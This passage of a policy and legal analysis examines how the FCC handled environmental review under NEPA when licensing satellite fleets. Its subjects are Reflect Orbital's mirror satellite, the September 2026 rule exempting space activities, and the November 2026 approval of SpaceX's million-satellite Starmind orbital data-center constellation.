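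The Bureau was also inconsistent about astronomy. It rejected the International Astronomical Union's request to keep the beam at least 160 km from observatories, partly because Reflect Orbital had already promised to coordinate with astronomers. The license requires the company to keep the commitments in its filings, so the Bureau made a promise about reflected light binding while denying that it had the authority to regulate reflected light. The full Commission had gone further in 2022, when it imposed conditions on SpaceX and counted them as a reason not to require a review.

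On August 6, Earthjustice, DarkSky, Environment America, PEER and the American Bird Conservancy, which had won the 2008 case, asked the FCC to reverse the approval, according to PEER's *Petition* (2026). SatNews reported that the request went to the full Commission. It did not suspend the license, which took effect the day the Bureau issued it. The commissioners have no fixed deadline for a ruling, and Reflect Orbital hoped to launch before the end of 2026, so the satellite could reach orbit before they rule.

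### What a million satellites might change

Under the FCC's old rules, these cases together let it presume that a satellite license was harmless, rely on the company's plans to reduce any damage, and leave the launches to the FAA. A court would accept the result if the FCC explained it reasonably. But the explanation the court accepted in 2024 depended on facts that are very different for Starmind.

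| | Second-generation Starlink, 2022 | Starmind |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 7,500 approved, of 29,988 requested | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Orbits | Lower than earlier Starlinks | 500–2,000 km |
| Dimming | Design changes under way, based on an existing fleet | A goal of magnitude 7 for a new and much larger satellite |
| Launches | FAA review complete | At least 5,000 Starship launches a year for the full fleet |

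The FCC's pollution finding would have been the hardest to reuse. The FCC found the two European studies persuasive for 7,500 satellites, and Starmind could have 133 times as many. Each would weigh roughly two to four times as much as a Starlink, so the mass burning up each year could be 320 to 500 times as great if all the satellites reentered and lasted equally long. Since the 2022 order, Daniel Murphy and colleagues have found metals from spacecraft in the stratosphere, and Christopher Maloney and colleagues have modeled the effects of much larger amounts. Neither study proves that Starmind would cause serious harm, but under section 1.1307(c) the FCC had to decide only whether it might.

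The FCC also could not have repeated its argument that critics were counting satellites it had not licensed, because SpaceX applied for all million Starmind satellites at once, though it might build far fewer. The FCC had already weakened that argument for Starlink in January, when it approved another 7,500 second-generation satellites (FCC, 2026). That brought the total to 15,000, half of the fleet it had once declined to consider as a whole.

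The risk of a collision is also less speculative for Starmind. In the Viasat case, the FCC put the chance of a Starlink collision at no more than 1 in 44 over a century. Combining SpaceX's own collision odds for Starmind with Starlink's failure rate suggests a collision every four or five years, counting only dead satellites below 600 km. A company or agency with satellites nearby would have a more concrete risk to cite than Viasat did, but it would still have to show that its own satellites were in danger.

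The FCC's reasoning in the Reflect Orbital case offered a way to avoid some of this. If light from a mirror is too remote from a radio license to matter, light from a data center's solar panels may be too. The argument is weaker for debris and reentry, because the Bureau accepted in the same order that the FCC's authority covers how operators dispose of their satellites. The FCC also enforces the five-year deadline for leaving orbit, so it would have difficulty claiming that the resulting pollution is unrelated to its decisions.

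The FCC's debris rules also did not consider the combined risk of collisions or casualties from a whole constellation, as the Bureau acknowledged in July. In 2020 the FCC had asked for comments on combined collision risk, but it had adopted no rule. It had also told opponents in licensing cases that broad questions belonged in a rulemaking, where everyone affected could take part. Yet when GAO asked for a broad review of the exclusion, the FCC postponed it and continued to decide applications case by case. That review was still unfinished in July 2026, and on September 30 the commissioners voted to exempt space activities from environmental review.

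## Whether the law reaches satellites in orbit, and the FCC's September 2026 rule

When opponents challenged Starlink, the FCC assumed that NEPA applied to satellites without deciding whether it did. In June 2023, Congress amended the law and defined a "major Federal action", the only kind that requires environmental study. The definition excludes agency decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The FCC and the satellite companies think this exclusion covers a license for a satellite in orbit. The groups behind the July petition disagree, because light, particles and fragments from satellites can reach the United States.

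### What Congress wrote in 2023

Under the new definition, NEPA covers an action only if the agency taking it determines that it involves "substantial" federal control and responsibility. The White House's earlier regulations had required control and responsibility, but not a substantial amount. Congress also listed several exclusions, and three of them matter for satellites:

- extraterritorial decisions, meaning those whose effects all occur outside US jurisdiction;
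- non-federal projects "with no or minimal Federal funding";
- non-federal projects with little federal involvement, "where a Federal agency cannot control the outcome of the project".

The word "entirely" makes the extraterritorial exclusion narrow. A license with even one real effect in the United States does not qualify, even if its effects elsewhere are much larger. The agency could still decide that the effects were too small to need a full study.

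"Jurisdiction" is less clear, because it can mean a country's territory or its legal authority over people and things outside that territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the objects on its registry while they are in space. Damage to an American satellite in orbit would happen within US jurisdiction only if NEPA used the word in that broader sense. The petitioners do not need the broader meaning for light or falling debris, because both can reach American soil.

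### The case for exempting satellites

The FCC proposed its new NEPA rules on August 7, 2025, by a vote of 3–0, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Unanimously Votes to Narrow Environmental Review Rules Under Amended NEPA* (2025). Most of the proposal was about wireless networks on the ground, but it would also treat space operations as extraterritorial. The public had until September 18 to comment and until October 3 to reply.

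*Satellite Biz Bristles At Idea Of Tougher FCC Enviro Oversight* (Cole, 2025) reports that satellite companies supported the idea and called their projects "inherently extraterritorial". SpaceX argued that under international law, space is outside every country's borders. The Outer Space Treaty bars nations from claiming sovereignty there, so a satellite 1,000 km above Texas is not in the United States.

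The companies' supporters also relied on the rule that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 case about securities fraud. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, told the FCC that NEPA had never applied to outer space and that Congress "knows how to apply U.S. statutes to outer space" when it wants to. For example, Congress extended US patent law to inventions made or used aboard US spacecraft, but NEPA has no similar provision.

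These are good arguments against using NEPA to protect space itself. If a satellite's only harm were crowding an orbit, the FCC would have a strong case for skipping the review. The Commercial Space Federation, an industry group, similarly told the FCC that space is not part of the "human environment" that NEPA protects.

The arguments are weaker for harm on the ground. Courts apply the presumption in *Morrison* when Congress has not addressed the question, but in 2023 Congress wrote its own test for NEPA, which depends on where the effects are and does not mention where the activity takes place.

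In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that NEPA applied to the National Science Foundation's plan to burn food waste at its Antarctic base. Antarctica, like space, has no sovereign, and the agency had made its decision in the United States. Under the 2023 wording, the same incinerator would probably be exempt unless its smoke reached the United States.

### The case for counting effects on the ground

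Astronomers and environmental groups wanted the FCC to apply that test to satellites. The American Astronomical Society said the FCC's proposal "ignores the substantial, well-documented effects that satellite operations have within the U.S.", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* (2025). DarkSky cited light pollution and the atmospheric effects of launches and reentries.

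The attorneys general of 15 states and the District of Columbia, and the county attorney for Harris County, Texas, also opposed the FCC's plans. They were concerned about the whole set of rules, including those for wireless networks. They argued, among other things, that the FCC has control over a project because it can revoke or modify the license.

The main physical effects fit the statute's test to different degrees. Reflected light is the simplest case because it reaches the ground, where people in the United States see it. NEPA's opponents can argue that it does little harm, but they can't argue that its effects are confined to space.

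Particles from burning satellites end up in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 km up. No treaty sets the height where a country's airspace ends, but the usual proposals are between 80 and 100 km. Under any of these limits, the particles above the United States would be in American airspace, where the country claims "exclusive sovereignty" under federal law. The FCC cites that law in the draft of its September rule to explain why it still reviews tall radio towers.

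Surviving fragments can also land in the United States. In a footnote to the draft, the FCC noted that its limit on casualty risk, 1 in 10,000 per satellite, applies to the whole Earth, and that the United States covers 1.867 percent of the surface. For one satellite at the limit, the U.S. share of the risk is about 1 in 536,000. If 200,000 satellites a year came down at the limit, the U.S. share would be 0.37 expected casualties a year, or about one every three years. If SpaceX's satellites drop nothing dangerous, as the company says, the figure would be zero. The FCC would have to examine that claim before it could conclude that all the effects were outside the country.

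Opponents also doubted that the FCC needed to change its rules. PEER wrote that NEPA had not burdened the industry or slowed deployment, because the FCC already excluded most projects and had never produced a full impact statement. The FCC confirms in its draft that none of its actions has ever required one. An impact statement for Starmind would have been a much larger burden than any satellite operator had faced.

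### Is reflected sunlight an environmental effect?

SpaceX told the FCC that reflected sunlight might not count as an environmental effect, a position that is hard to defend. One of NEPA's stated goals is to give Americans "esthetically and culturally pleasing surroundings", and courts have long accepted damage to a view as an effect that agencies may have to study. The FCC's own environmental rules have required an assessment for high-intensity white lights on towers in residential neighborhoods. A satellite's light is much fainter, but that affects only how significant the effect is.

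The FCC makes a better argument in the September draft, where it says it has no express authority over the environmental effects of "thermal, optical, and other emissions" outside the frequencies used for radio. Zhang (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers* that the FCC took a similar position in July, when it approved Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite. Congress gave the FCC control over radio. Light is also electromagnetic radiation, but it would be strange if that let the FCC regulate headlights or shop windows.

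However, the FCC could take light into account in a satellite license without having a general power to regulate it. It already decides how many satellites to approve and in which orbits, so it could approve fewer satellites or different orbits. In 2022 it put brightness conditions on Starlink's license, which later helped it defend that license in court.

If the FCC has no authority over reflected light, it would find it difficult to cite its own brightness conditions again as proof that a fleet will do no significant harm. It would have to rely on the company's voluntary promises or argue, as it did in September, that NEPA does not apply.

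### What *Seven County* changed

The FCC relied heavily on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the scope of NEPA reviews. The case was about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, approved the line after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra oil drilling the railway might lead to or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

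The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had dissented in the FCC's bird case 17 years earlier, wrote the main opinion. He held that an agency does not have to study the effects of a separate project, especially one it has no authority over. The board did not regulate oil wells or refineries, so it could leave their effects out of its review.

Kavanaugh also told courts to give agencies much more room in deciding how to carry out a review. They should accept an agency's choices about which effects to study, and in how much detail, if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He described the ruling as a "course correction" for courts that had become too demanding.

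The FCC's opponents can still use part of the opinion. Kavanaugh wrote that a project's own effects may need study even if they occur far away or years later. His examples were run-off that harms fish many miles down a river and emissions that drift downwind. Light from a satellite and particles left when it burns up are effects of the satellite itself and, unlike the oil wells, do not depend on another company building something.

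*Seven County* is a bigger obstacle to the petitioners' request for a joint review of every fleet. They can answer that different authorities oversaw the Utah railway and the oil wells, while all four applications for orbital data centers were pending at the FCC. The Court also did not overrule *Kleppe*, the 1976 case on proposals that are pending together. But other agencies have read *Seven County* broadly. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced that it would cut back its reviews of cumulative effects (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed a similar limit on its own reviews (E&E News, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). Given the deference that *Seven County* grants agencies, a court would probably let the FCC review each constellation separately.

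Deference helps the FCC less on whether NEPA applies at all. *Seven County* was about the contents of a study that everyone agreed the board had to prepare. The meaning of "entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States" is a question of law, and under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have to answer such questions for themselves. The FCC has more freedom to decide whether its control over an action is substantial, because Congress wrote that an action counts if the agency "determines" that it is.

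### Launches, reentries and the FAA

The FCC and its supporters argue that pollution from rockets is the FAA's responsibility. TechFreedom made this argument in *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn't Apply to Outer Space Activities*, calling the FCC's environmental review of satellites "at most, a backstop to the FAA".

The argument is strong for launches. Congress gave the FAA the power to license them, and the FCC cannot change a rocket's fuel or launch site. Under *Seven County*, agencies need not study "projects over which they do not exercise regulatory authority". In the 2024 Starlink case, the D.C. Circuit had already let the FCC rely on the FAA's launch review.

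The FAA usually reviews a certain number of launches from one site. In 2025, for example, it completed a review of up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas. Even if it reviews every site well, it may never add up the soot from the 5,000 or more launches a year that the full Starmind fleet would need. The joint FCC-FAA review that PEER suggested would solve this, but it is hard to find anything in the amended law that requires one.

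The FAA has also proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for certain commercial space licenses, which could substantially reduce the review of launches and reentries, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). If the FCC's role is to provide a backstop, as TechFreedom says, the FCC is giving up that role just as the FAA plans to reduce its own.

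The FCC cannot pass responsibility to the FAA for satellites that burn up. In the draft, the FCC says the FAA's authority covers launches and "controlled, non-destructive re-entries", such as the return of a crew capsule. A Starmind satellite is supposed to be destroyed on the way down, so it does not fit that description even if SpaceX steers it. The FCC, by contrast, reviews each operator's disposal plan and enforces the five-year deadline for leaving orbit.

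The FCC's two main answers were that its debris rules exist to protect radio services in orbit, and that the private operator "designs, controls, and executes its own plan for post mission disposal". Both are true, but they do not settle the matter. An agency can cause an environmental effect while pursuing another goal, and studying such side effects is one of the main purposes of NEPA. The operator does write the disposal plan, but the plan has to satisfy the FCC for the operator to get a license.

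### The rule of September 30, 2026

On September 9, the FCC published a draft order marked as open to change until the commissioners voted. Jewett reported that they voted on September 30 to exempt space activities, and SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported the same outcome. The wording and reasons discussed here come from the draft.

Under the old rules, the FCC presumed that a satellite license was a major federal action and then excluded it from study unless someone showed that it might do harm. Under the draft, the FCC would first decide whether something is a major federal action, and if it isn't, the FCC would not consider whether it might do harm.

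The draft automatically exempts satellites by amending section 1.1302 of the FCC's regulations so that no action connected with operations in space, such as launching or running a "space station", counts as a major federal action. FCC rules define a "space station" as any spacecraft with a licensed radio, so the term includes every orbital data center. The exemption covers any number of satellites, from one small research satellite to a fleet of a million.

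The FCC gave three reasons, each meant to be enough without the others:

- **Location.** The effects of space operations occur in space, which is outside US territory.
- **Control.** The FCC authorizes the use of radio frequencies but does not have substantial control over the satellites.
- **Funding.** The FCC does not pay for the projects.

Supporters of the rule emphasized speed. Ellis Scherer (2026), a policy analyst at the think tank ITIF, said opponents had "weaponized" NEPA to burden projects with delays and legal costs. A senior FCC official told Pirate Wires that some people wanted to "trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review". The FCC estimated that its reforms would exempt more than 14,800 wireless deployments from review over five years. Satellite operators mainly gained protection from petitions and lawsuits that might have forced a review.

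Neal (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's space policy director, wrote in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* that the FCC's separate requirements on radio exposure, antenna registration and orbital debris "remain fully in place". That is accurate, but none of those requirements limits a satellite's brightness or the metal it leaves in the atmosphere.

### How the FCC dealt with effects in the United States

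The FCC gave a full answer on the meaning of "jurisdiction". The Secure World Foundation had pointed to the United States' rights and duties over its spacecraft under the Outer Space Treaty. The FCC replied that these do not make space American territory, and that NEPA's exclusion refers to territory. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "located", and under it NEPA probably does not cover collisions in orbit when the damage stays there.

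The FCC did much less to answer the argument about light. It adopted SpaceX's reasoning that the "immediate effect" of a license is on the operation of satellites in space. But the exclusion covers a decision only if its effects are "entirely" outside the country, and it does not contain the word "immediate". The FCC also quoted a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Kansas that major federal actions do not extend to "second and third order effects". That ruling was about the independent acts of third parties, but a sunlit satellite reflects light onto the United States without any third party acting.

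For pollution from reentries, the FCC had a stronger precedent. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Friends of the Earth v. Export-Import Bank*, a case about U.S. government support for a natural gas project in Mozambique. Environmental groups argued that the project's carbon emissions would affect the United States. The judges found that the groups were unlikely to win because such "indirect domestic effects" were not enough to bring a foreign project under NEPA. They required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the agency's action and the effects in the United States.

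The ruling came six weeks after the July petition and is the FCC's best support for its reading of the 2023 exclusion. Like carbon dioxide, alumina from satellites spreads around the world and harms any one country through a series of changes in the atmosphere, so a court might well treat the two alike.

The comparison with the Mozambique gas project fails for light and falling fragments, which reach particular places directly. It is also somewhat inexact for alumina. The gas project was under another country's government, and its emissions were a small part of a worldwide total from many sources, whereas satellites already release far more aluminum into the upper atmosphere than meteors do, and the FCC licenses the largest fleets.

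The FCC avoided much of this by saying that its critics had not described any actual effect in the United States. It dismissed their comments on the atmosphere as a "vague and attenuated specter" of possible harm. Some of the comments it cited offered little evidence, and they dated from 2025, before anyone had applied to launch an orbital data center. But researchers on a NASA plane had found metals from spacecraft in the stratosphere over Alaska in 2023. The FCC's discussion of space does not mention those measurements or the models of what larger amounts of these metals might do.

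Uncertainty about the harm would be a reason to find the effects insignificant or to ask for an assessment, but not a good reason to find that they occur entirely outside the United States. The FCC therefore answered the claim that space is under US jurisdiction, but not the claim that effects from space reach the United States.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also found this ground uncertain, according to *美聯邦通信委員會釐清衛星政策 太空活動免環保法審查* (林, 2026). The institute thought the FCC's lack of control and funding fit the amended law, but that research on reentries left some doubt about the extraterritorial exclusion.

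### Does the FCC control a satellite fleet?

A court could reject the argument about location and still uphold the rule based on the argument about control. The FCC pointed out that a satellite's operator decides how to design, build and run it, and that many of the effects people worry about depend on its physical design, such as the size of the solar panels and the metal in the frame.

Much of the reasoning comes from the draft's discussion of cell towers, where it is more convincing. A licensed wireless company can often put its antennas on existing towers, and state and local governments decide where it may build new ones. If the company loses its license, the tower can stay up and serve someone else.

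Very little of this is true of Starmind. SpaceX applied to launch and operate a particular fleet, and it cannot run that fleet from satellites already in orbit. No state or city decides which orbits it may use. The FCC concedes that its licenses cover "some technical parameters, operational characteristics, and orbital location of the spacecraft". The agency can also approve only part of a fleet, as it did in January when it put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites. It is hard to see how an agency that decides how many satellites may fly, and where, "cannot control the outcome of the project".

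The FCC's strongest reply is that Congress left agencies to decide whether their control is substantial. If an agency reasonably finds that it is not, the FCC says, "that is the end of the matter". A court might accept this, since the statute uses the word "determines". But the finding would still have to be reasonable, and a judge could ask why the FCC's power over the number of satellites, their orbits and their disposal does not count as substantial control.

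The FCC also wrote that it may find that an action is not covered by NEPA, but may not treat an action as covered if doing so would exceed its powers under other laws. The basic point is correct, because NEPA gives agencies no new power to regulate. But studying an effect is different from regulating it. A study of reflected light would not require the FCC to set a brightness limit, and it could help the agency decide how many satellites to approve.

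The FCC's funding argument may be too broad. The agency cited a 2025 decision by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, that NEPA does not cover a project lacking either federal funding or federal control. SpaceX is paying for Starmind, so on that reading NEPA would not apply. But the same reading would also exempt many privately funded mines, pipelines and power plants that need federal permits, and agencies have reviewed such projects under NEPA for decades.

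The answer may depend on what counts as the "action", because the funding exclusion applies to a "non-Federal action". Building Starmind is a private action, but granting the license is a federal one. In its discussion of wireless networks, the FCC acknowledged that either description was possible, but argued that the result was the same because it lacked control in either case. If a court treated the license as the action and found that the FCC had substantial control, SpaceX's private funding would not be enough for the exclusion to apply.

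The FCC kept environmental review for antenna towers that must be registered, generally those over 200 feet tall or near an airport, because it shares responsibility with the FAA for keeping them from endangering aircraft. A single tower can therefore still need an environmental assessment, while a fleet of a million satellites cannot. The distinction has some legal basis because a specific statute covers towers, but the FCC also has specific rules for where satellites fly and how they leave orbit.

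### The fallback exclusion and pending applications

The FCC prepared for a possible loss in court. It wrote that each part of the new rules should survive if a judge strikes down another. It also kept its old categorical exclusion for any action that is found to be a major federal action. If a court decided that NEPA covers satellites, the FCC would therefore go back to presuming that a satellite license has no significant environmental effect.

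Opponents would then have to petition for an assessment under section 1.1307(c), which the draft keeps. The draft removes section 1.1307(d), under which FCC staff could call for an assessment themselves. Even a clear victory over the exemption would therefore give the July petitioners another chance to persuade the FCC that a fleet may cause significant harm, but not the joint study they wanted.

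The fallback also has a weakness, because the FCC supported it with figures for towers, not satellites. To show that the exclusion is still justified, the FCC wrote that communications infrastructure has long had limited environmental effects. Between July 2024 and January 2025, companies filed 6,452 applications to register towers, and only 51 of them, or 0.79 percent, required an assessment. In 2022, congressional auditors had asked the FCC to check whether the exclusion suited large satellite constellations, and a count of tower applications does not do that.

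The FCC wrote the changes for space into Part 100, which it had adopted in July to replace its existing satellite regulations. Part 100 had not yet taken effect when the FCC published the draft, but the FCC chose not to amend regulations that would soon be replaced.

That timing may matter little for companies that had already applied. The FCC presented the exemption as the correct reading of a law in force since 2023, so it could use the same reasoning for applications filed before the vote. Pirate Wires expected the rule to weaken the pending challenge to Reflect Orbital's mirror, which the FCC had approved in July. Applications from SpaceX, Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space were still pending on September 30, and the FCC ruled on the SpaceX application eight weeks later.

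## The FCC's approval of SpaceX's million satellites

The FCC's Space Bureau approved Starmind on November 25, 2026, the day before Thanksgiving, in order DA 26-1273. "DA" stands for "delegated authority", which means that FCC staff made the decision without a vote by the commissioners. The commissioners had voted in 2022 on SpaceX's 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, and Starmind is up to 133 times as large. Chairman Brendan Carr announced the approval on X.

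### What the license allows

Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) describes the decision as a partial authorization. The satellites will normally communicate by laser through the Starlink network, and SpaceX may use radio in emergencies and as a backup for tracking and controlling them. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) describes the radio permission a little more broadly, saying it covers radio links that supplement the laser links between satellites.

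The license allows SpaceX to use the Ka-band, a range of satellite frequencies from roughly 18 to 30 GHz. SpaceX must coordinate with the federal government's systems in that band and stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. Neither condition is much of a burden, since the company had already promised not to interfere with other systems.

| | What SpaceX asked for | What the FCC decided |
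|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Orbits | 500–2,000 km in January; six groups at 550–1,002 km in May | Six combinations of altitude and tilt, at 500–1,002 km |
| Radio | Backup use only | Backup use, with conditions in the Ka-band |
| Deployment deadlines | None | Four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Disposal above 600 km | Higher orbits or orbits around the Sun, as alternatives to reentry | Decision deferred |

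The FCC therefore approved no satellites between 1,002 and 2,000 km, where a dead satellite could stay in orbit for centuries. This was little or no concession, because SpaceX had already left those altitudes out of its May letter.

According to Radar Digital, the FCC did not consider the data centers' economics, computing efficiency or cooling in its decision. That is reasonable for an agency that licenses radio, but Carr defended the approval by citing the computing power the satellites would supply, and the country will get little of that benefit if they prove impractical.

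SpaceX must also report to the FCC every January 1 and July 1. According to Newsweek, the reports must include how many satellites communicated with Earth during the period, how many SpaceX has deployed in total, and how many it has removed from operation. These figures could help outsiders estimate how quickly SpaceX is replacing its satellites, but they would not show how bright the satellites are or how much metal they leave in the air.

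### The deadlines

SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines, which would normally have required half the fleet by November 2032 and all of it by November 2035. The FCC still set deadlines but allowed much more time. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* gives the four dates. The last column below shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to add each day if it deployed only the minimum by each deadline, not counting replacements.

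| Deadline | Satellites deployed | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

At 33 satellites per Starship, SpaceX would need about 21 launches a day in the last two years. Starting sooner could make the early deadlines easier. Elon Musk told an investment conference in November that the first Starmind computers might launch in the third quarter of 2027, though he called that a guess, Inquisitr reported. SpaceX would then have about eight years to reach 100,000 satellites, which would take roughly one full Starship a day.

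News reports differ on whether SpaceX has to build the whole fleet. Inquisitr called the million satellites a "hard requirement", while Newsweek wrote that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch them all. Radar Digital is probably right that SpaceX must meet the deadlines to keep its authorization, but that nobody is ordering it to build anything.

Under the FCC's long-standing rules, a company with no working satellite at its first deadline loses the license. If it misses a later deadline, it keeps the satellites it has in orbit and loses permission for the rest. If the FCC treats Starmind the same way and SpaceX has 30,000 satellites in orbit in November 2035, SpaceX's license will cover 30,000.

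Until that date, SpaceX needs only one working satellite to keep its permission for a million. Amazon had accused SpaceX of "warehousing" orbits, and the schedule partly supports that complaint, because other companies will have to plan for nine years around a fleet that may never exist. Starlink's history suggests that SpaceX will launch far fewer than a million. It sought permission for 42,000 Starlinks and has slightly more than 11,000 in orbit. The same share of Starmind would be about 260,000 satellites.

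The deadlines also discourage caution. SpaceX had offered to start small and measure the effects, and the petitioners wanted the FCC to make that approach binding. The FCC instead set a minimum number of satellites that SpaceX must launch by each deadline. If SpaceX launched 10,000 satellites in 2030 and waited five years to see what happened when they burned up, it could lose permission for most of the other 990,000.

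SpaceX's first large deadline requires it to launch 100,000 satellites, about as many as Hainaut thought large telescopes could tolerate from all operators combined.

The license lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is operating. It would expire in 2042, only two years after the final deadline, if that happens in 2027, and in 2048 if it happens in late 2033. SpaceX would presumably ask to renew it in either case.

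### Old satellites above 600 km

The FCC found SpaceX's commitments on orbital debris sufficient, according to Radar Digital. But SpaceX also wanted the option of moving satellites above 600 km to "graveyard" orbits, or sending them into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up. The FCC said it did not have "sufficient information" about those plans, so SpaceX must apply to modify its license before it deploys any satellite it intends to dispose of in either way.

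This affects most of the fleet, since at least 800,000 of the full million satellites would fly above 600 km. NASA had raised the same problem in March.

The FCC had been more cautious about Starlink in January, when it postponed its decision on every second-generation satellite meant to fly above 600 km. For Starmind, it approved the higher orbits and postponed a decision only on alternative ways for satellites to leave them. According to Radar Digital, SpaceX could apparently start launching to those orbits now if it committed to bringing the satellites back down.

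That would be better for orbital traffic but worse for the atmosphere. With the fleet at full size, about 200,000 satellites would burn up each year instead of about 40,000. The FCC's postponement therefore encourages SpaceX to choose the method that releases the most metal into the upper atmosphere. A joint environmental review could have compared the two options, but the FCC considered only the debris.

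### Environmental review, astronomy and the atmosphere

The FCC did not require an environmental assessment, because the commissioners' new rule treats operations in space as extraterritorial and therefore not subject to NEPA. Radar Digital dates that rule to October, presumably because the FCC released the final text after the September 30 vote.

In the Starlink cases, the FCC had assumed that NEPA applied, so it had to respond to the studies its critics had submitted. Under the new rule, it no longer had to decide whether a million satellites might cause significant harm.

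Marcia Smith reported for SpacePolicyOnline.com that the FCC also said any effects on the environment or astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. This argument is separate from the one about NEPA, and a court could accept one and reject the other. NEPA's exclusion depends on where the effects of a decision occur, while the FCC's jurisdiction depends on the powers Congress has given it.

On astronomy, the claim is hard to reconcile with the brightness conditions in Starlink's 2022 license, or with the FCC's April 2026 decision to credit an operator for limiting light pollution. If the FCC can count such efforts as a public benefit, it should be able to count the lack of them as a harm. It could at least have asked SpaceX for a more definite plan to dim the satellites.

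The American Astronomical Society (AAS) had filed one of the petitions against the license. After the approval, it urged the FCC to consider optical and infrared astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency." This is the AAS's best point, because the FAA licenses the rocket, but no agency other than the FCC approves the satellites' design or number.

Similarly, before SpaceX launches the satellites, nobody has to study the metal they will release into the atmosphere when they burn up. Radar Digital notes that the FAA still has to assess the environmental effects of the launches, but its authority does not cover satellites burning up. The FCC does have power over disposal, and used it in the same order to withhold approval of the graveyard orbits. It is odd for the agency to control whether a satellite burns up but treat the resulting pollution as outside its responsibility.

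### Did the FCC answer the July petition?

DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility had mainly asked the FCC to pause licensing until it had studied all the fleets together. The FCC effectively refused that request when it approved Starmind. It is unclear whether the agency has formally answered the three groups. Radar Digital lists Amazon, Viasat and the AAS as the opponents whose petitions the FCC rejected, and does not mention the July petitioners.

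The September rule is the closest thing to an answer to the petition, because if NEPA does not apply to satellites, the FCC has no duty under it to prepare a joint study. But it is a general rule, not a decision on the petition, and the FCC began work on it in August 2025, almost a year before the petition was filed.

The petition was late as an objection to SpaceX's license, so the FCC had some reason to give it less attention than the petitions filed in March. But its lateness does not justify leaving the request for a joint review unanswered, because that request had no deadline.

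The requested review could still cover Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space, which were waiting for licenses for up to 159,600 satellites. But a joint review without Starmind would miss most of the combined effects the petitioners wanted the FCC to study. If the review included Starmind, the FCC would be studying a fleet it had already approved, and could respond to the findings mainly by changing the other licenses.

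### The September filings

Companies can keep writing to the FCC about an application after the comment period ends, as long as they put these "ex parte" filings on the public record. SpaceX gave the FCC some of the most important facts about its satellites this way.

In January, SpaceX asked for permission to leave parts of the FCC's standard technical form incomplete. The request, quoted in Finviz's *FCC Invites Elon Musk's SpaceX to Comment on Orbital Datacenter Plan*, covered its radio beams and the arrangement of its orbital planes. SpaceX supplied some of the missing details in the May letter. In September, as Boley and colleagues note, it told the FCC that a satellite could reach 1,500 square meters, almost twice the area it had given in May.

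The new figure affects several estimates of harm. A matte sphere of that size would look almost twice as bright (0.7 magnitudes brighter). The effect on collision odds depends on which part of the satellite grew. A larger radiator would change SpaceX's estimate, but larger solar panels would not, because SpaceX had left the panels out of its calculation.

On September 22, the Center for Space Environmentalism, an advocacy group, responded to an ex parte communication from SpaceX (*Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re*, 2026). In its March 23 reply comments, the group had objected that SpaceX dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering" and failed to address them (Center for Space Environmentalism, 2026).

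By September, the official reply period had been closed for six months. A small group that follows the case closely can still respond to a late filing, but most of the people who wrote to the FCC in the spring probably never saw the new dimensions. The FCC could have invited another round of comments after the May letter. That would have taken a few weeks, and the license gives SpaceX seven years to launch its first satellite.

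### Reactions to the approval

Carr presented the decision as part of a contest with other countries. "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence," he said in a statement that Newsweek quoted. In a reply to Carr's announcement, Musk said Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world". Newsweek also reported that Chinese state media had described plans for AI data centers in space within five years and for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

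Competition is the strongest argument against the pause the petitioners wanted. In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement, so a review that began in July 2026 could have lasted until mid-2028, about a year after Musk hopes to launch the first satellites. But SpaceX could test a few satellites without a license for a million. The FCC could have approved a small first batch while it studied the rest, as it did in 2022 when it approved a quarter of the second-generation Starlinks SpaceX had requested.

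The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and that the fleet would undermine decades of federal spending on observatories. A week later, *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space* (Brogan, 2026) described alarm among astronomical organizations.

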